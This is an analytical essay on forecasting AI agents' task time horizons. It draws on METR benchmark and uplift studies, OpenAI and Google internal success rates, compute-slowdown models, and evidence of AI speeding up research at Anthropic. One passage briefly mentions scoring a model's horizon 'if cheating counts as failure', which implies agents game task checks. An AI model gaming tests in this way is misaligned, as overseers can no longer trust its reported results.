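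Some of these habits had improved a lot, but others hadn't. Repeating a failed action accounted for 12 of 31 failed GPT-4 runs but only two of 32 failed o1 runs. Giving up early or submitting without checking accounted for eight of the GPT-4 failures and 16 of the o1 failures. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, so the increase may not mean that o1 was more careless. But an agent that submits too early usually gets no error message or other warning that would help it correct the mistake.

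### Context

To test the effect of context, Kwa and colleagues took five recent problems from their own code and split one in two, making six tasks. They gave these to GPT-4o, o1 and an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The project's maintainers scored the solutions as they would a colleague's work. A solution got 1 if they could use it as it was, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, 0.25 if it needed small changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

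On four of the six tasks, all three models scored zero or almost zero. On the other two, o1 averaged about 0.9 and 0.85, Claude 0.45 and 1, and GPT-4o 0.35 and zero.

One of the four failed tasks only required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in about five minutes and a contractor in 93, but the models never managed it in about 30 runs. The contractors and the models seemed to struggle for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools, and one had to ask what bootstrapping was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with how the parts of the codebase fitted together.

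The contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers, so a 40-hour horizon measured in contractors' time equals roughly two to eight hours of a maintainer's time. The difference is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or nine to 17 months if each doubling takes four months. These are upper estimates for long projects, where learning the code takes up a smaller share of the time.

This looks more like a fixed multiple than a slower trend, mainly because the time an outsider needs to learn a project doesn't obviously depend on which AI model is doing the work. That argument is theoretical, and the data come from only three models released within one year, too few to show a trend. The multiple could also shrink if agents get better at keeping notes and learning a codebase.

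The experiment used real problems that METR had not selected for automatic scoring, and people judged the solutions. Yet the agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times. A forecast that multiplies separate penalties for context, messiness and human scoring may therefore count some of the same difficulty three times, although six small tasks are very weak evidence for this.

### When people judge the code

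Benchmarks usually accept code that passes a set of tests. A maintainer also cares whether the code is readable, has its own tests and documentation, and will cause trouble later. METR found that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the whole result, compared with when a program checks part of it.

In that August 2025 study, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but none of the passing solutions that METR reviewed was ready to use. Bringing one up to standard would have taken 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

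So "none usable" and "mostly done" both describe the result. A developer who used this help on every task, fixed the 38% of attempts that passed, and did the other tasks by hand would save about 25% of the total time. This estimate excludes the time spent writing instructions, waiting, and identifying failed attempts.

Reviewing an agent's work and redoing its failures can easily take as much time as the agent saves. In timings from METR's own code, maintainers took an average of three and a half minutes to review each solution. For a problem they could fix in five minutes, an agent that always succeeded would save them a minute and a half. An agent that succeeded half the time would add a minute on average, since they would review every solution and still do half the problems themselves. Handing the reviews to contractors wouldn't help much. Contractors took eight minutes per solution and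 agreed with each other far less, with correlations of 50% to 60% compared with 88% to 91% for maintainers.

In March 2026, METR published a larger comparison in which maintainers reviewed agents' solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. This result applies to first drafts, because the agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments as a human contributor normally would.

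Rejecting half the passing solutions has the same effect as making tasks longer, by a factor that depends on how often the agent passes. On tasks where an agent passes the tests half the time, its rate of acceptable work falls to 25%. With a slope of 0.6, that is equivalent to making the task 3.6 times as long, or losing about seven months of progress at the recent rate. On easy tasks where it passes 95% of the time, the rate falls to about 48%, equivalent to making the task 34 times as long. If maintainers rejected half the passing work at every length, the rate would never reach 50%, so the agent would have no 50% horizon even though its code was often useful.

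The 2025 study tested only one model, so it can't show a trend. The 2026 comparison covered models from different dates, and acceptance by maintainers seemed to rise more slowly than test scores. That would support the slower-trend reading, but the evidence on the rate of improvement was only suggestive. The gap could also plausibly close, since developers can train models to write tests and follow a project's style, and an agent that revises its work after a review should satisfy more maintainers than one that gets a single attempt.

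### Whether AI makes developers faster

METR has also tested how AI affects people's speed at their normal work. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

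The trial tested agents where they were weakest, because these developers already had the context that makes a maintainer so much faster than an outsider. Its results apply less to people working on unfamiliar code. The developers' mistaken beliefs matter because forecasters often have to rely on estimates by AI companies' staff of how much faster AI makes them.

By early 2026, new data described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggested that more recent models do speed developers up materially. Developers from the first trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in about 4% less, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect.

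METR thinks the true speed-up is larger than these figures and that the trial's design is no longer reliable. Some developers declined to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and didn't want to risk working without it. For example, if AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and does nothing for the other five, but the developer keeps the first five out of the trial, the measured speed-up is zero.

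Trials that time each task separately also make developers look slow when they work on several tasks at once. A developer who runs three agents side by side and finishes all three tasks after three hours has completed one task an hour, but such a trial would record three hours for each task.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, avoids both problems by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains a language model. The pilot randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

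The pilot compares one AI model with another, so its figure of 1.8 isn't directly comparable with the results of the earlier trials, which compared AI with no AI. It is also much less realistic, because the task is very similar to one of the RE-Bench problems, with a goal set by someone else and a result that can be timed. The pilot shows that a better model can save researchers a lot of time on clean work, but not how much of that saving would remain on a messier project.

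These results don't convert neatly into a time horizon. The change from a slowdown to a speed-up within about a year is some evidence that agents became more useful for real work as benchmark scores rose. But the trials used different groups of people, and the later one was biased by an unknown amount, so they can't show whether progress on real work has kept pace with the benchmarks. The gap between the two could be a fixed multiple, with real usefulness following the benchmarks after a delay. It could also be growing, if agents now finish much longer tasks but people still spend most of their day deciding what to do and checking the agents' work.

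### Tasks that need judgment

The tasks METR added in November 2026 are closer to the parts of research that its original suite leaves out. Two of them, for example, have no answer that a program can look up. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers score the design. This is part of METR's own job, and it involves choosing something worth measuring and a sound way to measure it. In the other, a model scores philosophical arguments, and METR compares its performance with people's.

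Models were worse than people at scoring arguments, according to Newsroom America. This matters for research because scientists constantly have to decide whether an argument supports its conclusion. An agent that can't tell a good argument from a bad one will also have trouble reviewing other agents' work.

Models' evaluation designs improved over the year. METR described models as "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the statement that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Perhaps a design can clear the bar without being good enough for a researcher to want to use it.

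Ratings like these can't give a doubling time. Nobody knows how much a design must improve to go from clearly below the bar to slightly above it, or how many hours of human work that improvement represents. Two ratings a year apart would fit steady progress, a recent jump, or a slow approach to a ceiling. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative evaluations, wasn't surprised that models fell short, and thought much more work was needed.

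The slower trend is worth taking seriously for messy work and work that needs judgment. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is much harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

Epoch AI found one exception to the recent acceleration, the second version of the WeirdML benchmark, and it loosely fits this explanation. Models work on WeirdML without external tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working that way. The exception suggests that progress may speed up mainly in the kinds of work developers train for, though this is uncertain because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The benchmark is scored automatically, so the result is not direct evidence about judgment.

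If the doubling time fell from seven months to four for work that a program can check, but stayed at seven for work that needs judgment, the gap between the two horizons would widen about 2.4-fold every year. A forecaster who corrected for today's gap and then used the four-month doubling time would still give too early a date for work that needs judgment, because the gap would keep growing.

Judgment may improve partly as a side effect of training on other things. The evaluation designs got better within a year even though nobody can score them automatically. Developers might also find ways to train judgment more directly, for example by using researchers' ratings or the results of experiments as rewards. Both are slower and more expensive to collect than test results.

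The messiness ratings suggest that the tasks AI agents can complete are shorter by a fixed multiple when the software work is moderately messy. The ratings are poor evidence about work that needs judgment, because the tasks in METR's original suite required so little of it. Naam argues that the gap is already widening on real work, citing what OpenAI and Google have published about the tasks their staff give to AI.

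## Task horizons measured inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published two reports in 2026 on how agents are changing its own research. *Research acceleration*, subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", came out on September 6, and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* followed on November 18. They cover work that researchers needed done anyway, so nobody chose the tasks to suit a benchmark.

### How OpenAI judged success

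For the September report, OpenAI used records of coding-agent sessions from its research organisation, which includes managers and people who build infrastructure. It used an AI classifier to assess whether the agents had succeeded, and sorted the tasks into bands by the estimated time a person would take. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and its graph of success rates omits points with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

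Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make the reported success rate much higher or lower than the true rate. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 30 of the other 60. The reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Tasks with clear outcomes are probably also easier to check than the rest of research, and agents tend to do better on tasks that are easy to check.

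In the six months before the September report, humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in the same report that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction. The November figures are stricter, counting only tasks that agents finished without intervention.

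### What agents finished alone

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November success rates for two bands:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the figures may not match September's. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the improvement could come from stronger models or from better choices about what to delegate.

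Success also varied by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the lower figure as a 75% failure rate. That goes too far, because the other 75% may include tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in.

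At METR's average slope of 0.6, making tasks about 16 times as long should lower the success rate from 79% to 25%. The kind of work matters more here than a tenfold difference in length, unless inference code also takes people much longer than monitoring does.

Researchers value agents highly despite these rates. In October, the median researcher's daily agent use would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

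### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, thinks the companies' data contradict forecasts that extend METR's graph. In November, he calculated that horizons extrapolated from the graph were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) had already made a sceptical case about recursive self-improvement in September.

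Naam also estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

Naam's source for Google is the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on October 13. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved. A nine-minute horizon is consistent with these findings.

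The ratio of 33 for OpenAI compares its internal horizon with an estimate for matching models, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the ECI of the model behind the company's data.
2. Convert it into a time horizon. A common way to do this is to take models that have both an ECI and a METR horizon, h, and fit a line of the form log₂(h) = α + β × ECI. The line then gives an h for any other model with an ECI.
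3. Divide the result by the internal horizon. If OpenAI's internal horizon is 12 minutes, a ratio of 33 means that the conversion gave about 6.6 hours.

One objection is that this conversion is indirect. If four ECI points corresponded to one doubling, a four-point error would double or halve the ratio. At that rate, the two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's overall and software scores would make its software horizon about 1.4 times too long.

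METR's own result for Astra provides a check that doesn't use the ECI. Astra's implied 80% horizon of seven to ten hours is 35 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. But the ratio depends on which model the researchers were using. GPT-5.6 Sol has a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and its implied 80% horizon would be only about nine to 14 times OpenAI's figure.

The 133-fold ratio is much less reliable. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is about three or four times as long as METR's November result implies, so the conversion probably inflated the ratio by a similar factor.

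Naam also compares the companies' figures with the original AI 2027 scenario, a comparison that doesn't use the ECI, and gets ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google. But by the end of 2025 models were already far behind that scenario's curve on METR's own tasks, so these ratios reflect both the scenario's forecasting error and the difference between benchmarks and real work.

### Whether the gap is growing

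Naam argues that the gap is widening because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The success rates in OpenAI's two bands allow a rough check of this claim.

On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 at the shorter length and −0.62 at the longer one. With METR's formula, this gives:

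b = −0.16 + 0.62 = 0.46

50% horizon: 0.16 / 0.46 ≈ 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, or about 133 minutes

80% horizon: 1.386 / 0.46 ≈ 3.0 doublings below that, or about 16 minutes

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The same calculation for March shows how much each horizon grew:

| Horizon | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
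| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

If METR's horizons double every four months, they grow about 3.4-fold in seven months. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so it fell only a little behind, while its 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold. Most of the apparent widening of the gap therefore comes from using the 80% horizon.

That choice makes the result fragile, because 16 minutes is far below the two-to-eight-hour tasks that determine the curve. If October's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time about six months. The 50% horizon would have moved by only eight minutes. Data on short tasks would make the 80% estimate more reliable, but with these two bands it is safer to compare horizons at 50%. At that level, METR's 40 hours is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

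### Impossible tasks and harder tasks

Naam has responded to critics who say that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. His general reply is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them, and that data from real work should now count for more than extrapolation. The bias towards clear-cut tasks is a good reason to doubt that a benchmark horizon describes a researcher's daily work. But data from real work have problems too, including impossible tasks.

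A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or may not give it the information it needs. Like faulty benchmark tasks, such requests cap the success rate that even a perfect agent can reach.

If 15% of tasks in both bands were impossible in both months, excluding them would raise the 80% horizon from 13 minutes to 17 in March and from 16 minutes to about 34 in October. The doubling time would then be about seven months instead of 19. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the slow growth in the 80% horizon.

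But impossible tasks can't explain the whole gap. Even if half the tasks were impossible, excluding them would give an 80% horizon of about four and a half hours, still below the 6.6 hours from the ECI.

The effect of the mix of tasks is harder to judge. As models improve, staff may hand over work they would previously have kept, which would lower the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-coding tasks. If researchers go from delegating equal numbers of each to three coding tasks for every monitoring task, the agent's overall success rate falls from 52% to about 39% with no change in ability.

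Some evidence suggests that people are delegating more ambitious work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users outside the company who submitted at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The September report also describes a shift inside OpenAI towards longer and higher-level tasks.

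Sorting tasks by human time removes the effect of longer requests, but not the effect of a shift towards less familiar or less clearly specified work of the same length. The bias could also go the other way, since researchers learn which tasks agents do well and may avoid the rest. The data don't show which effect is larger, so they can't establish a precise growth rate for the agents' ability.

### Whose hours count

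METR's times and OpenAI's may also differ in how well the people being timed know the project. METR times newcomers, who took five to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the project, a two-hour task at OpenAI might count as a 10- to 36-hour task on METR's scale.

This could account for a large part of the gap. At 50% success, a factor of 18, the top of the range, would explain all of it. At 80% success, the adjustment would shrink Naam's 33-fold ratio to between about two and seven. The real adjustment is probably smaller, because learning the code takes up a smaller share of a long task than of a short one.

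Ordinary errors in the human times matter less. Even the consistent 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would only reduce the 33-fold ratio to about 14-fold.

None of this refutes Naam's practical point. A company wants to know how much of its own researchers' time agents can save, and the insiders' hours are the right measure of that. But a gap that comes from knowing the project may stay roughly constant as models improve, and extending the 80% trend from March to October assumes that the gap will keep growing.

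### The missing data from Anthropic

Naam's comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which may have better research agents than OpenAI or Google. A lead at Anthropic wouldn't affect the 33-fold ratio, because that ratio compares OpenAI's internal results with an estimate for matching models. It could affect the 133-fold ratio, which uses the best models from any company. If Anthropic's internal horizon were 33 times as long as OpenAI's, Anthropic would be five doublings ahead, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months. That is unlikely because the companies have similar benchmark scores.

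Naam responds by asking for the data. Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

Anthropic does publish an index of the share of its research work that its Claude models lead. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude to rate them.

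The share of work that an AI leads can't be converted into a task horizon, because it doesn't show how often the AI succeeds at tasks of a given length. If Claude leads a quarter of the work, it might be doing thousands of one-hour tasks or a few projects that take weeks. The growth in this share is striking, but it could reflect changes in what staff delegate as well as better models.

### What the data imply for month-long projects

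OpenAI's figures are the best public evidence that agents are making progress on real research tasks that take most of a day. The agents' success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. But a work-month is about 30 times as long as a six-hour task, the middle of that range.

Extending October's curve to 167 hours, or one work-month, gives a success rate of about 5%. An agent with a 40-hour horizon and METR's average slope would succeed on about 22% of tasks that long. The 50% horizon would have to double a little over six times to reach a work-month on OpenAI's tasks, and about twice on METR's.

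Dividing METR's horizons by 33 would probably be too pessimistic for projects this long, since newcomers' learning time would matter less. But a success rate on separate tasks doesn't show whether an agent can combine them or recover after an early result turns out to be wrong.

OpenAI's success rates also exclude work that researchers chose not to delegate. In September, very little of its coding agents' output was high-level planning still, and people set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

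The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, commenting on Anthropic's index, predicts that the work between tasks will remain a human bottleneck. In his view, AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the essential work that is hard to formalise. Agents' contributions to GPT-6.2 Astra are a reason to doubt that this division of work will stay the same. Testing the prediction would require measuring how often agents complete whole projects, including choosing what to do next.

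## What could make the trend slow down or speed up

The simplest forecasts assume a constant doubling time. It could lengthen if growth in computing power slows, if the recent gains from reinforcement learning fade, or if AI companies agree to slow development. It could shorten if each doubling is easier to achieve than the last, or if AI speeds up its own development.

### Slower growth in computing power

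Time horizons and the computing power that companies use to develop models have both grown exponentially since 2019. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grew half as fast, the horizon would too.

They start from a model's training compute, the amount of computation used to train it. Better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so the horizon depends on the two multiplied together. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithms is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute for experiments. If training and experiments each take a constant share of the total, then:

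growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth rate of total compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and r is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when compute for experiments rises by 1%.

The forecast requires γ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with similar slopes in both families. They estimated γ at about 0.45, which means that doubling the horizon by increasing training compute alone would take about 4.6 times as much compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

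One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth continues at about the historical rate until around 2028 and then slows. Under this forecast, agents reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% success, they reach it seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the growth of compute halves two years from now. A horizon the old trend would reach in one year isn't delayed. One it would reach in three years takes four, and one it would reach in five years takes eight.

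Time horizons have since doubled much faster than every seven months, the rate these forecasts started from. At the recent rate, they would grow from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours to one month in about eight months. A slowdown in 2028 would come too late to affect that milestone, but it could still delay horizons of many years.

The model also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits the discovery of algorithms. Including human researchers in the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The assumption matters more if AI can supply large amounts of research labour, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop applying if that led to runaway progress.

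Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both statements fit the model, because it treats algorithms as a product of compute. A better test of the model is whether progress can speed up without faster growth in compute, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that it can.

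### A one-time boost from reinforcement learning

Another argument for a slowdown is that spending on reinforcement learning can't keep growing as fast as it has. It can rise much faster than a company's training budget while it is a small share of that budget, but once it makes up most of the budget, the two have to grow at about the same rate.

The trend could slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget. Suppose a company's training budget grows fourfold a year, while its spending on reinforcement learning starts at 1% of that budget and grows sixteenfold a year. The share rises to 4%, then 16%, then 64%. It can't quadruple again, so spending on reinforcement learning can then grow only about fourfold a year. If the horizon, the length of tasks agents can complete, is proportional to a fixed power of that spending, its growth rate halves, because growing sixteenfold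 is the same as growing fourfold twice. A doubling time of three and a half months would become seven months.

The timing of the last acceleration supports the argument. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index (ECI) started rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% that October. Both dates are close to the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI also found that the best non-reasoning models improved by about six ECI points a year, while the frontier has gained about 14 a year since reasoning models arrived.

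A LessWrong post responding to METR's January release used this argument to predict a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure doesn't show one, but the most recent part of the record is less clear. The increase from the early Claude Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours in April to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is 1.2 doublings. Each took about four months if the frontier reached 40 hours at the start of September, or about six if it got there on November 20. That could be the start of a slowdown, but METR measured the two models on different suites, and Mythos Preview's interval extends to 55 hours.

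The post also predicted that AI would make companies' research about twice as fast only once horizons reached about six months. According to METR, Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled in speed when the best measured horizon was about a week. The boost from reinforcement learning may be fading while AI's help with research makes up for it.

### Limits that companies set themselves

Companies could also slow down deliberately. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on pretraining loss and other measures. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and lower values are better. A company would not cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models.

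Kaplan published Anthropic's loss data in response and wants to collaborate on shared measures, but has reservations about using loss as a limit. One difficulty is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still lengthen its models' time horizons.

This is only a proposal so far. If companies adopted it and it worked, growth would probably pause at each limit, and a forecaster could add the pauses to the forecast as fixed delays.

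### If each doubling gets easier

An agent that can work on a project for a week must already be able to plan, keep notes and correct its mistakes. It may need little additional ability to work for two weeks. If so, later doublings of task length should take less time than earlier ones.

Suppose the first doubling takes time T and each one takes a fraction d less time than the last. The doublings take T, T(1 − d), T(1 − d)² and so on, and the total for n of them is:

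T × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) / d

As n grows, (1 − d)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches but never exceeds T/d. If the first doubling takes four months and d = 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

The next table shows how long it would take to reach three thresholds from a 40-hour horizon if the first doubling took four months.

| Threshold | Doublings | Constant doubling time | d = 5% | d = 10% | d = 20% |
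|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 23 months | 20 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| 125 years (250,000 hours) | 12.6 | 50 months | 38 months | 29 months | 19 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 80 months | 40 months | 20 months |

The choice of d hardly matters for a one-month threshold but can more than halve the wait for 125 years.

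It is very hard to estimate d from past data. If the doubling time had fallen smoothly from seven months to four over the roughly nine doublings between early 2024 and late 2026, d would be about 6%. But the data would fit just as well if the doubling time had dropped once in 2024 and then stayed constant, in which case d would be zero.

The upper limit of T/d also doesn't depend on the starting horizon. With T at four months and d at 10%, an agent with a one-second horizon would pass every threshold within 40 months, and so would an agent with a one-week horizon. A forecaster who chooses this curve therefore assumes much of the answer before looking at what agents can do.

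The first AI 2027 timelines model included accelerating growth of this kind. titotal examined the model and its code in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted some of the criticism. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic found moved one median forecast from August 2027 to November 2029. That shift combines the effects of all the corrections, so it doesn't show how much of the error came from the growth curve.

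Physical limits make an infinite horizon at a finite date less plausible. With d at 10%, the thirtieth doubling would take less than six days. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the length of each feedback cycle rapidly approaches zero. In AI development, a cycle includes training a model and using it to build the next, which currently takes much longer than six days.

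Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If the first doubling took four months and the next ones took a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, each would be shorter than the last, but their total time would have no upper limit. Over the next few doublings, this growth could be hard to distinguish from growth that does become infinite.

### What METR found at Anthropic

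METR's November assessment is the strongest public evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

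The main public measurement of acceleration comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes AECI as combining about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into a single scale. Analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it. The ratio of the second slope to the first shows how much faster the index has risen since that date.

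METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

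Growth in training compute has not sped up, so the strict version of the argument by Whitfill and colleagues would predict no acceleration. This is a problem for that version, but not a decisive one, because their theory also includes compute for experiments, which may have grown faster. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't properly test either explanation.

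METR's horizon data are too imprecise to confirm or contradict the 1.9-fold figure. Among Anthropic's models, the horizon doubled about every 3.9 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, and about every 2.4 months from there to the early Mythos Preview, a 1.6-fold speed-up. But if Mythos Preview's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, 8.5 hours, the second doubling time would be about 5.5 months, a slowdown.

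### Doubts about the acceleration

A single large improvement can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose an index rises steadily by 14 points a year, apart from one six-point jump in the middle of the last year. A straight line fitted to that year's results would rise by 23 points a year, 1.6 times the steady rate.

Claude Mythos Preview might have been such a jump. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone could support this interpretation, but argues that it fails once the newer internal models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview combined with a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep matched the data quite well. dprkay tentatively thinks that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and became twice as fast only recently.

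nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that was still active in November 2026. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't. Anthropic's progress then sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. On this view, each company sped up once, and the industry's frontier didn't speed up twice.

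This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since some of their models were already on the faster trend. METR mentions two other possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. nostalgebraist's explanation is also consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It doesn't explain why METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now, but the reasons for that judgment are redacted.

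Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. dprkay points out that the index may hide changes in the rate of progress, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do.

In December, Kaplan's article mentioned an internal model with an AECI of 186.3. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) compared this with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. On dprkay's reading of METR's graph, the index is now rising by about 29 points a year, so the 6.9-point gap represents about three months of progress. A commenter replied that the new score was on trend. A score on trend is evidence that the fast pace has continued, but not that the pace is still increasing.

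### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment, estimates that if progress has doubled in speed, AI must be giving researchers roughly a tenfold boost.

Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. Suppose the two used to contribute equally, half a unit each per year. If total progress doubles to two units a year while compute still contributes half a unit, algorithms have to contribute one and a half units, three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds of progress, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

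Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by compute for experiments. With the same compute, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much labour.

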